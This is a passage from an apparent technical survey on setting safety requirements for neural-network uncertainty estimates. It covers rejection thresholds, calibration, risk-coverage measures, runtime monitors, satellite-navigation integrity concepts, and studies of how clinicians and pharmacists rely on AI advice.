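where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of missing the sign down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough. To confirm the error rate to within half of that margin, Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images.

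The limit per image depends on the confirmation rule. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, *p* could be about 0.17, but the system would also confirm more signs that aren't there. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

The weak point is the assumption that errors on successive images are independent. These images show the same sign from nearly the same place, and Pai concedes that the assumption is false. In the worst case, the network fails on all 12 images of one sign in ten and on no others. It still meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the tolerated share. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must verify on real, correlated sequences. This works if the testers check the limit per sign as well as the limit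 per image.

Cima and colleagues explain that some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct them. Other errors occur where the network had little training data or the task is harder, and these are likely to persist in the next image. Filters that combine successive images usually assume that errors are uncorrelated, so Cima and colleagues ask developers to look for persistent errors, for instance by comparing average errors across different operating conditions.

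Pai's requirements limit the detector's misses without an uncertainty estimate, but the same budget can include one. If the system missed the sign in 1 of 100 taxi operations, an estimate that flagged 98% of these failures in time would leave 2 unflagged failures per 10,000 operations.

### A rejection threshold from costs

Another way to set the rejection threshold is to compare costs. The basic rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow, is to reject an output when the expected cost of accepting it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. Suppose an accepted error costs 1,000 times as much as a rejection. The expected cost of accepting an output with error probability *p* is then 1,000*p* times the cost of a rejection, so the system should reject every output with an error probability above 0.001.

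A network can meet a common calibration requirement and still lead the system to accept outputs it should reject. Suppose the estimated error probability for a group of outputs is 0.0005 and the true value is 0.005. The gap of 0.0045 is well within a limit of 0.01 on the expected calibration error. But the system accepts these outputs because of the low estimate, and accepting one does as much harm on average as rejecting five.

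Costs are often hard to state, because few people want to say how many aborted landings are as bad as one crash. Franc and colleagues examine two alternatives that don't require stating costs. Engineers can limit the error rate among accepted outputs and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of outputs to accept and minimize the error rate among them. The researchers prove that the best strategy is always to accept an output if its error probability is below some threshold.

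The thresholds can differ greatly. Suppose 900 outputs each have a 0.1% probability of error and another 100 each have a 5% probability. Accepting all 1,000 gives an average error rate of 0.59%, so a 1% limit on the average error rate among accepted outputs lets the system accept them all. A cost rule with a threshold of 1% would reject the 100 riskier outputs.

The two alternatives have the advantage of needing only a good ranking of the outputs, whereas the cost rule also needs the stated probability to be right, at least near the threshold.

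### Decision calibration

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration in terms of the decisions that people or systems base on predictions. A decision maker has a list of possible actions, a loss function that gives the loss for each combination of action and true outcome, and a rule that turns predicted probabilities into an action. Predictions have decision calibration for a set of loss functions and rules if the expected loss calculated from the predictions equals the true expected loss for every combination of loss function and rule in the set.

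As a result, if a decision maker always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the predictions, no other rule in the set would have led to a lower average loss, and the decision maker knows the average loss in advance. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the corresponding guarantees of ordinary calibration "no regrets" and "no surprises".

The definition can be tested at a single rejection threshold by checking whether the number of errors among the accepted outputs matches the sum of their stated error probabilities, apart from chance. If a system accepts 10,000 outputs with a stated error probability of 0.0005 each, there should be about 5 errors. If the true error probability is actually 0.005, there will be about 50.

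Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top class is equivalent to decision calibration for accepting or rejecting an output, whatever loss is assigned to a rejection. This calibration is therefore the right property for a rejection threshold, and the network in the cost example fails only because the tolerance of 0.01 is ten times the threshold of 0.001. Calibration of the top class is not enough for other decisions, such as whether to brake when missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a signpost.

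Calibration for every possible decision requires the full list of class probabilities to be right, and the data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues show that the growth is only polynomial if decision makers choose among a limited number of actions, such as a car that can only continue, slow down or stop. Their correction method improved decisions based on networks that classified skin lesions and everyday photographs. Like other forms of calibration, it gives guarantees on average over a population but not for any single decision.

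*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a related measure, the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the predictions, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The scale of this measure is a problem for safety. If an accident is a loss of 1, a rejection is a loss of only 0.001. The stated 0.0005 with a true value of 0.005 gives a calibration decision loss of about 0.0045, so a limit of 0.01 would again let this error pass. The paper also defines the loss for one fixed decision, which suits a requirement better because engineers can express the limit in rejections.

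### Errors among accepted outputs

In selective prediction, a system may withhold uncertain outputs. Researchers describe such systems with a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of outputs that the system accepts and is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains how to draw the curve. Testers keep only the most confident outputs, calculate the error rate among them, and repeat this for every share from a single output to all of them. In the skin lesion simulation from the first section, one point on the curve is an error rate of 1.8% with 80% of the outputs accepted.

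*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to count the errors. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs, which is 1.8% in the skin lesion case. For a patient, this is the chance that an accepted diagnosis is wrong. Generalized risk is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which is 1.8% of 80%, or 1.4%. An accident calculation that starts from all uses per hour needs the generalized risk. In the invented case with the radar, that risk must be at most one in a million.

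Many studies summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that the usual area, based on selective risk, gives too much weight to errors with high confidence, and they propose the area under the generalized curve. This changed the ranking of confidence scores on 5 of 6 data sets. The choice of area matters to researchers who compare methods, but a deployed system has one threshold, so its requirement should apply to the point on the curve at that threshold.

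Recalibration usually doesn't improve the curve. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that a correction that preserves the order of the confidence values cannot fix errors in their ranking. If a network exceeds the limit on accepted errors at the required share of accepted outputs, the developer therefore needs a more accurate network or a score that better separates errors from correct outputs.

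### Why retention needs its own limit

A system that rejects every output accepts no errors, so it meets any limit on accepted errors. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum for retention, the share of correct outputs that remain after rejection. Retention was low for Patel and Jung's car detectors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study on identifying molecules, similarly fixes the tolerated error rate and then measures the share of outputs that the system can still accept.

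Retention also affects safety because the fallback has its own risks. If a system rejects one of the network's 10 outputs each hour, and the fallback leads to an accident once in ten million uses, the fallback alone adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which would use up the network's entire share in the invented case.

An average retention rate can hide unequal treatment. Rabanser shows that an operator can deliberately lower a network's confidence for a chosen group of people, and so deny them service, while overall performance stays high. The retention limit should therefore apply within each group and condition, as the limit on errors does.

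*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compared methods by two measures that fit this pair of limits. The remaining error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but have confidence above the threshold, which equals the generalized risk. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all outputs that are correct and have confidence above the threshold. Dividing this rate by the network's accuracy gives the retention.

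The researchers tested the plain softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, ensembles of seven networks, and two methods that train a network to output its own confidence. Learned confidence lets the network use hints about the right answer during training but penalizes it for using them. Evidential deep learning predicts a distribution over the class probabilities. The test images showed handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and ten kinds of everyday objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

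Ensembles gave the best combination of the two measures on all three datasets. On the digits, they reduced the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss of correct outputs. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, the remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2%, but only if the remaining accuracy rate fell to 75%. Since about 88% of the outputs were correct to begin with, this means retaining about 85% of the correct ones.

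The plain softmax did surprisingly well on traffic signs, although other methods could reach lower error rates there. The researchers attribute the softmax's performance to the small network they used. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it was much less useful for removing errors. The researchers left evidential deep learning out of the traffic sign comparison because it did not work reasonably well on that data.

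On CIFAR-10, at the setting with 2% remaining errors, about one error in six went unflagged. The invented case allows only one in a thousand. The benchmark counts every error equally, so a system might do better or worse on the few that are dangerous. The test images came from the same collections as the training images.

### Can a monitor relieve the network of its burden?

Some engineers hope to avoid strict requirements on the network by adding a monitor. An ASTM standard describes such a design for unmanned aircraft. A simple, trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simple, trusted fallback when safety is at risk. An uncertainty estimate with a rejection threshold can serve as the monitor.

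Cima and colleagues accept that this can be a valid solution where it is possible, but doubt that it often is. Recognizing danger can be as hard as the task itself. For example, a monitor has to find an aircraft to detect that a traffic detector has overlooked it. If the monitor must be that complex, they argue, developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the detector. They also question the fallback, because a car that stops on a motorway or an aircraft that stops on a runway isn't safe. Switching between the two functions can also create new and unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, so a network that fails often would still not do its job.

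They conclude that the network, the filter behind it and the detector of unfamiliar inputs should together have a high assurance level, and that adding an outside monitor cannot lower that level. The assurance level determines how rigorously developers must work. The report is similarly cautious about estimates that a network learns to output, because they make sense only for inputs that resemble the training data. Developers should check the calibration of these estimates carefully, especially before a filter uses them.

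One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, especially when the checker has information the network doesn't. The report describes an aircraft that taxis using a network to follow the centre line, while satellite and inertial navigation check that it stays within its margins. Valentin and colleagues compare the predicted runway corners with the known shape of the runway. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model to recognize when a detector has missed a person, even if the detector's internal signals look normal. But a foundation model is itself a large neural network, so this example partly supports the objection.

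A monitor also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Without an estimate, the network in the invented case would be allowed at most one dangerous error per million outputs. An estimate that flags 90% of these errors would allow the network to make ten times as many, and one that flags 99.9% would allow a thousand times as many. A limit on retention addresses the worry that the network may rarely do its job.

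Current monitors help much less than that. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested monitors for a landing camera, including on images with simulated fog and noise. Combining a monitor for the operational design domain with one for unfamiliar images lowered the study's measure of remaining hazard by a little over a third, from 0.202 to 0.127. The measure of lost availability rose from 0 to 0.275, partly because the second monitor also rejects images that the network handles well. Adding a third monitor, aimed at the network's own errors, helped little on the images with simulated fog and noise.

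The reply therefore seems right in principle, but the objection describes current systems better. An uncertainty estimate can help meet the limit on accidents, in proportion to the share of dangerous errors it has been shown to flag. This is easiest in landing, where the runway's shape is known and a pilot can usually break off the approach. The estimate helps least when a traffic detector misses an aircraft, because the detector gives estimates only with its detections.

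## What does satellite navigation show about bounding errors?

Aviation already has formal requirements for error bounds in satellite navigation. An aircraft's receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. It cannot measure the error of that position in flight, just as a neural network cannot measure the error of its own output, so the requirements apply to an error bound that the receiver calculates.

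GPS alone cannot reliably bound an aircraft's vertical position error as it descends to a runway. The United States and Europe therefore operate augmentation systems, called WAAS and EGNOS respectively. Ground stations at precisely surveyed positions measure the errors in the satellite signals. Other satellites broadcast corrections and a bound on the error that remains after each correction. The receiver uses these bounds much as a landing system uses the standard deviation that a network reports for each runway corner.

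### Six terms and their values

The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the main terms, some separately for horizontal and vertical errors.

- The alert limit is the largest error that an operation tolerates without a warning.
- The protection level is the receiver's current bound on its position error. The error may exceed it only with a very small probability.
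- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning in time.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of the problem and the warning.
- Continuity is the ability of a service that works at the start of an operation to continue without an unplanned interruption.
- Availability is the share of time in which the service provides reliable information.

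The document also lists the International Civil Aviation Organization's requirements for a Category I precision approach. On this approach, the pilot may descend on instruments to a height no lower than 60 metres, and must then see the runway or break off.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 10 to 35 m |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
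| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Probability of losing the service | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% |
| Horizontal error, 95% of cases | at most 16 m |
| Vertical error, 95% of cases | at most 4 to 6 m |

The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) defines an approach as lasting 150 seconds. The permitted probability of losing the service during that time is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, 400 times the permitted integrity risk. The requirements thus allow far more interrupted approaches than dangerous errors without a warning. The continuity commitment for EGNOS is weaker than the requirement in the table. Even in the best-served part of Europe, it allows a 10⁻⁴ probability of losing the service per 15 seconds.

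### Which combination is dangerous?

If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver notifies the pilot that the approach is unavailable. The alert limit is based on the operation, not on test data. The US authorities, for example, examined whether pilots of all types of aircraft could still avoid obstacles with a vertical limit of 35 metres. The table shows four cases with that limit.

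| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m | The aircraft uses the position, and the bound holds |
| 50 m | 5 m | The receiver withdraws the service, although the position is good |
| 20 m | 30 m | The bound fails, but the error is still tolerable |
| 20 m | 45 m | The bound fails, and the aircraft uses a dangerously wrong position |

Only the last case is dangerous. The receiver gives no warning, because it knows the protection level but not the true error.

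The *WAAS Performance Standard* requires an investigation, and possibly a design change, if an error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert. This applies even to an error that does no harm by itself, such as one of 30 metres with a protection level of 20. The same rule would suit neural networks, because errors beyond the protection level should be more common than errors beyond the alert limit and so can reveal a bad estimate before it causes an accident.

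### Bounding the tails

To calculate a protection level, the receiver multiplies the standard deviation of the position error by a factor *K*:

protection level = *K* · σ, with σ² = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the stated standard deviation of measurement *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the change in position per metre of error in that measurement. For Gaussian errors and a permitted probability of 10⁻⁷, *K* is about 5.33. A vertical protection level of 35 metres then allows a standard deviation of at most 6.6 metres in the vertical position.

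The factor is right only if the errors remain Gaussian out to one case in ten million, and satellite errors do not. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) explains that these errors can look Gaussian near the middle of their distribution, but errors beyond two or three standard deviations are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The WAAS record suggests the same. Its vertical error is typically within 1.6 metres 95% of the time, which would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 metres if the errors were Gaussian. The largest error among 24 American sites was 11.6 metres, or about 14 times that standard deviation.

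Engineers therefore use an overbound, a simpler distribution with tails at least as heavy as the real ones. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, credit the idea to a paper by DeCleene from 2000. If *F*(*x*) is the true probability of an error below *x* and *G*(*x*) the stated one, then

*G*(*x*) ≥ *F*(*x*) for *x* < 0, and *G*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) for *x* ≥ 0.

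In words, the stated probability of an error beyond any given size, in either direction, must be no smaller than the true one.

Suppose 99% of errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 1% from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The standard deviation of all errors together is 1.04 metres. Multiplying it by 5.33 gives a protection level of 5.5 metres, but errors exceed that level with a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 6,500 times the permitted 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian needs a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres to bound these errors down to a probability of 10⁻⁷, which raises the protection level to 13.3 metres.

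A calibration test would reject the safe standard deviation of 2.5 metres, because its 95% intervals contain 99.9% of the true values. Calibration measures penalise intervals that contain too many true values as well as those that contain too few, whereas an overbound may be too wide but never too narrow. If good calibration is the only requirement, a developer who widens the estimates to cover rare errors could fail the test.

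A Gaussian's tail shrinks too quickly to bound a heavier tail at every error size. Maliet and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers require the bound to hold only out to errors as rare as the specified integrity risk. Test data rarely include errors that rare, so engineers have to assume the tail's shape beyond the data. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption, but it would need about ten million calibration cases to give a finite interval at a miss rate of 10⁻⁷.

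Wide bounds also reduce availability. Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2024), in *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding*, constructed a bound from a mixture of Gaussians and reduced the average vertical protection level by more than half compared with an established Gaussian method. Compatibility is an obstacle because many existing applications calculate protection levels with equations that assume Gaussian tails, according to *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*, a column in the trade magazine Inside GNSS. Klushyn and colleagues similarly offer two versions of their camera network, a Gaussian version for filters that expect one and a version with the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution, which fits the observed errors more closely.

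### When errors add up

A position error is a weighted sum of measurement errors, so bounding each measurement error helps only if the weighted sum of those bounds also bounds the position error. DeCleene proved that it does if the errors are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

Real error distributions are often lopsided or have several peaks. Maliet and colleagues show that engineers can drop the conditions on the distribution's shape if they widen the protection level. At a risk of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, the protection level must grow by 14% for ten sources of error and by 84% for a hundred. A landing camera that locates four corners has eight coordinates, so the increase would be modest.

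They cannot so easily drop the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a position error is the sum of ten errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the ten are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is 3.2 metres. If they are always equal, it is 10 metres, and a calculation that assumes independence would understate it about threefold.

### Checking measurements against each other

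An overbound describes errors in normal operation. GPS receivers also use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to detect faults. A receiver has to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its clock. Four satellites are just enough to determine these four unknowns, so if one measured distance is wrong, the calculated position shifts and the receiver can't detect it. With a fifth satellite, a faulty distance is usually inconsistent with the others, and with a sixth, the receiver can identify the faulty satellite and exclude it.

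The receiver finds the position that best fits all the measured distances. It then takes the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and fitted distances, divides each by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. As in the test of uncertainty realism, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution if the stated standard deviations are right and the errors are independent and Gaussian. But the degrees of freedom here equal the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The receiver raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, which engineers choose from the permitted rate of false alarms. The residual test does not need the true values, so it can run in flight.

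Valentin and colleagues adapted the method to their landing camera. Each of the four runway corners has two image coordinates, which gives eight measurements. The aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to corners with larger standard deviations. It then calculates where the runway corners, whose real locations are known, should appear in the image and compares these points with the network's predictions.

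The researchers used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from LARD, the same public collection as in the conformal runway study. They cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels containing the runway. The average error was 0.80 pixels for the least accurate of three networks and 0.50 for the most accurate. They tested the uncertainty estimates only on the least accurate network, whose predicted standard deviation was typically about 1 pixel. Its estimates were close to calibrated but slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, the researchers suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%.

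In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and far corners with such a large error, so the residuals were large. The researchers then simulated the same mistake on all validation images. The resulting sums of squared residuals were clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions, which closely followed the theoretical distribution.

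This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one large, simulated error. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates and does not show how small an error the method can detect. The researchers call for further validation on real-world images.

The method also cannot detect errors that resemble a movement of the aircraft. If all four corners lie 3 pixels too far to the right, the image looks almost as if the camera had turned slightly, and a wrong orientation fits it nearly perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual, but other errors can also go undetected. The fit adjusts six quantities to match eight numbers, so six of the eight independent ways in which the corners can be wrong leave practically no residual when the errors are small. This leaves two degrees of freedom, compared with four to six for a GPS receiver,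 which usually has eight to ten satellites in view. Locating further points, such as runway markings, would add two measurements each, but they would come from the same image and the same network.

### Which direction of error is safe?

Overstating the standard deviation is safe when computing a protection level, because it widens the bound and at worst causes an unnecessary refusal, but it is dangerous in the residual test.

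| Use | Standard deviation too small | Standard deviation too large |
|---|---|---|
| Protection level | Errors exceed the bound without a warning | The receiver refuses safe approaches |
| Residual test | False alarms interrupt approaches | Faults go undetected |
| Weight in a filter | The filter trusts the sensor too much and understates its own error | The filter makes too little use of the sensor and overstates its own error |

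If the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, it exceeds a threshold *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2), so a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the sum grows by a factor of 1.44, and the rate rises to about one in 120. For a threshold set to give one false alarm in ten million, the same understatement raises the rate to about one in 73,000, or 140 times the intended value. Overconfidence that is barely visible in a calibration plot could therefore violate a continuity requirement.

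If every standard deviation is instead twice the true value, false alarms almost disappear, but a fault must be twice as large to trigger the test. Underconfidence therefore makes the test less sensitive. Valentin and colleagues explain this effect correctly, but then recommend slight underconfidence on the grounds that it keeps the test more sensitive. Their 20% correction is still reasonable, since it is meant to remove overconfidence, not to add a margin.

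A requirement could resolve the conflict by specifying two separate standard deviations for each output: an overbound for the protection level and a best estimate for the residual test. Alternatively, the protection level can include the largest error that the test might miss. Overstating the standard deviation then weakens the test but also widens the bound, so the result stays safe, though the system is available less often. The landing system of Valentin and colleagues has no protection level that could compensate for a weaker test.

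### What does not carry over to a camera

Satellite engineers know the main sources of error in their distance measurements. The European Union lists satellite clocks and orbits, distorted signals, the atmosphere, reflections and receiver noise. Engineers can often use physics to predict how an error varies. The delay in the ionosphere, a charged layer of the upper atmosphere, causes about three times as much error for a satellite near the horizon as for one overhead. Nobody has a comparable list for a neural network, or a formula for how its errors grow in fog.

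Ground stations also measure some of the errors as they occur. In October 2023, disturbances in the ionosphere made EGNOS approaches unavailable for limited periods in parts of southern and northern Europe. The protection levels had risen above the alert limits, as intended, and the operators detected no dangerous error without a warning. A landing camera has no ground stations to measure how the day's weather affects its neural network.

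The error records of satellite navigation and neural networks differ just as much. WAAS has been in service since 2003, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a long series of reports on its performance, including *WAAS PAN Report 91*. A neural network's error record loses some of its value whenever developers retrain the network, and 1,261 validation images provide little evidence about errors that may occur once in ten million cases.

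A long record of measured errors was not enough to justify a lower error bound for WAAS. By 2008, no valid measurement at the reference sites had shown a vertical error above 12 metres while the approach service was available, but the calculated protection levels at those sites were 16 to 28 metres. With a bound of 12 metres, approaches with the 35-metre limit would always have been available, and the system could even have supported automatic landing. The *WAAS Performance Standard* rules out such a bound because "past vertical error statistics are not a sufficient basis for approval". The bound also has to cover rare conditions that may be missing from the record.

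Even satellite errors are only approximately independent. Inside GNSS calls independence "virtually never true", because signals from different satellites pass through related parts of the atmosphere and reflect off the same surroundings. The column concludes that engineers cannot demonstrate the conditions for a guaranteed bound in practice and have to assume them. Independence is much harder to justify for the errors in four corners that one network finds in one image, since a dirty lens or a gap in the training data can affect all of them.

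Successive images don't solve this problem, because their errors are typically correlated too. If 25 images share the same 5-metre error, a filter that treats the errors as independent will report an uncertainty of about 1 metre, while the error remains 5 metres. In their 2024 paper on estimating an aircraft's position from runway corners, Valentin and colleagues suggest using only images far enough apart in time, or a filter that models the correlation. Both remedies require measuring how long the network's errors stay correlated.

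## What changes when a person acts on the estimate?

A radiologist, pharmacist or pilot may misread an uncertainty estimate, ignore it or have too little time to consider it, whereas a Kalman filter always uses the standard deviation as its equations prescribe. A calibrated estimate can therefore still lead to bad decisions when a person acts on it, and only studies with people can show how often. Most of these studies come from medicine.

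### Misreading, overreliance and underreliance

People often confuse how well a system performs overall with how reliable a particular output is. Suppose an AI flags 90% of women with breast cancer and 5% of healthy women, and 9 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. Among 10,000 women, it flags 81 with cancer and about 496 without, so only 14% of the flagged women have cancer. A doctor who mistakes the 90% detection rate for a flagged woman's chance of having cancer overstates her risk more than sixfold.

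*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, didn't improve decisions. Information about its performance on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants given this information didn't report understanding the system better, so asking users whether they understand a display is a poor test of whether it improves their decisions.

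People can follow wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance), and the balance varies widely even within one medical specialty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answers. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who were right at first rejected its wrong answer 65% of the time. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* adopted correct advice only 10% of the time and rejected wrong advice 86% of the time. Liability may push doctors towards overreliance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting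 that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with an AI.

### Showing a confidence value

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accept or reject each bottle. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the others also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 runs of the network with Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

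| Situation | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Showing uncertainty did not raise overall accuracy. Pharmacists with the histogram decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds on average depending on the situation, and caught more wrong drugs, but they also rejected more right ones when the AI advised accepting. The researchers consider this a good trade because giving a patient the wrong drug is worse than checking a bottle a second time. But their evidence that the histogram helps when the AI wrongly advises accepting is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles of this kind, so the 83.3%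 and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

The extra caution could lead pharmacists to reject many correctly filled prescriptions. An average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, nearly all correctly filled. At the rates in the first row, its pharmacists would wrongly reject about 70 a week with the histogram and about 10 with the advice alone. The true difference may be smaller. The researchers made the AI wrong in 21% of the trials, compared with about 1.5% in normal operation, and the frequent errors may have made the pharmacists more cautious.

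Other results are mixed. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an uncertainty score with each classification of a blood cell and still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so trusting the score would have misled the experts in those cases. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that when nine physicians saw an AI's uncertainty about its outlines on spinal scans, they trusted the outlines more (3.8 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale) and reviewed them faster (39 seconds rather than 45). These changes are improvements only if the physicians still notice the bad outlines.

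The clearest benefit comes from a randomized trial with 72 physicians (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, but Wang's results suggest that the rating for each case helped more than the benchmark figure.

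### Showing a set of answers

A display can also show a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", with a stated coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, whose size varies with the uncertainty, than with sets of a fixed size. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists received either one suggested reading of an ECG or a set of possible readings. The sets led to more accurate diagnoses, particularly in complex cases (a gain of 0.53 standard deviations) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (0.67). The researchers simulated the AI, so the result supports the format, not a particular algorithm.

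A list of possible answers does not always help. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarizes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning worked best. Unlike a conformal set, a list of diagnoses from a language model has no stated coverage.

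*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set with guaranteed coverage is underdefined. For example, the set "pneumonia or heart failure" doesn't show how likely each condition is, so a doctor can't use it alone to decide whether to treat one, treat both or order another test. Calibrated probabilities for each condition would let the doctor compare the expected harm of these options.

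### What happens after a handover?

The mammography simulations in the first section assumed that radiologists judge cases handed over by the AI as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians judged whether hospital patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The analysis covered the diagnoses that the AI usually got wrong.

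Working alone, the clinicians were right 66% of the time. Seeing the AI's mostly wrong predictions lowered this to 56%. When the screen displayed "the model defers to you" instead of a prediction, accuracy was 64%, so withholding the predictions prevented most of the drop. But the clinicians made different errors, missing 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% when working alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but the roughly 35% increase in missed treatments was.

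Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although all had first confirmed that they understood it. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. The researchers chose by hand which predictions to withhold, and the AI was right on only 10% of these. A real uncertainty estimate would probably be worse at choosing them.

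### Learning to defer

A rejection threshold takes account only of the network's likely error. In learning to defer, the system also learns when a person would do better. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). If an error costs 1 and a handover costs *c*, the system should hand over input *x* when

*h*(*x*) + *c* < *m*(*x*)

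where *m*(*x*) is the network's error probability and *h*(*x*) the person's. A fixed threshold on *m*(*x*) is the best rule if the person is equally good at all cases. To learn *h*(*x*), developers need cases with both the true answer and a person's decision.

Suppose a network processes 1,000 cases and correctly estimates its error probability as 1% for 700 clear cases, 10% for 200 doubtful ones and 30% for 100 very doubtful ones. A generalist misjudges 6% of the doubtful cases and 35% of the very doubtful ones. A specialist misjudges 6% and 15%, or 12% and 25% if they must rush through all 300. The table shows the total number of errors by the network and the person.

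| Cases handed over | Generalist | Specialist with enough time | Specialist short of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| The 100 very doubtful | 62 | 42 | 42 |
| All 300 | 54 | 34 | 56 |

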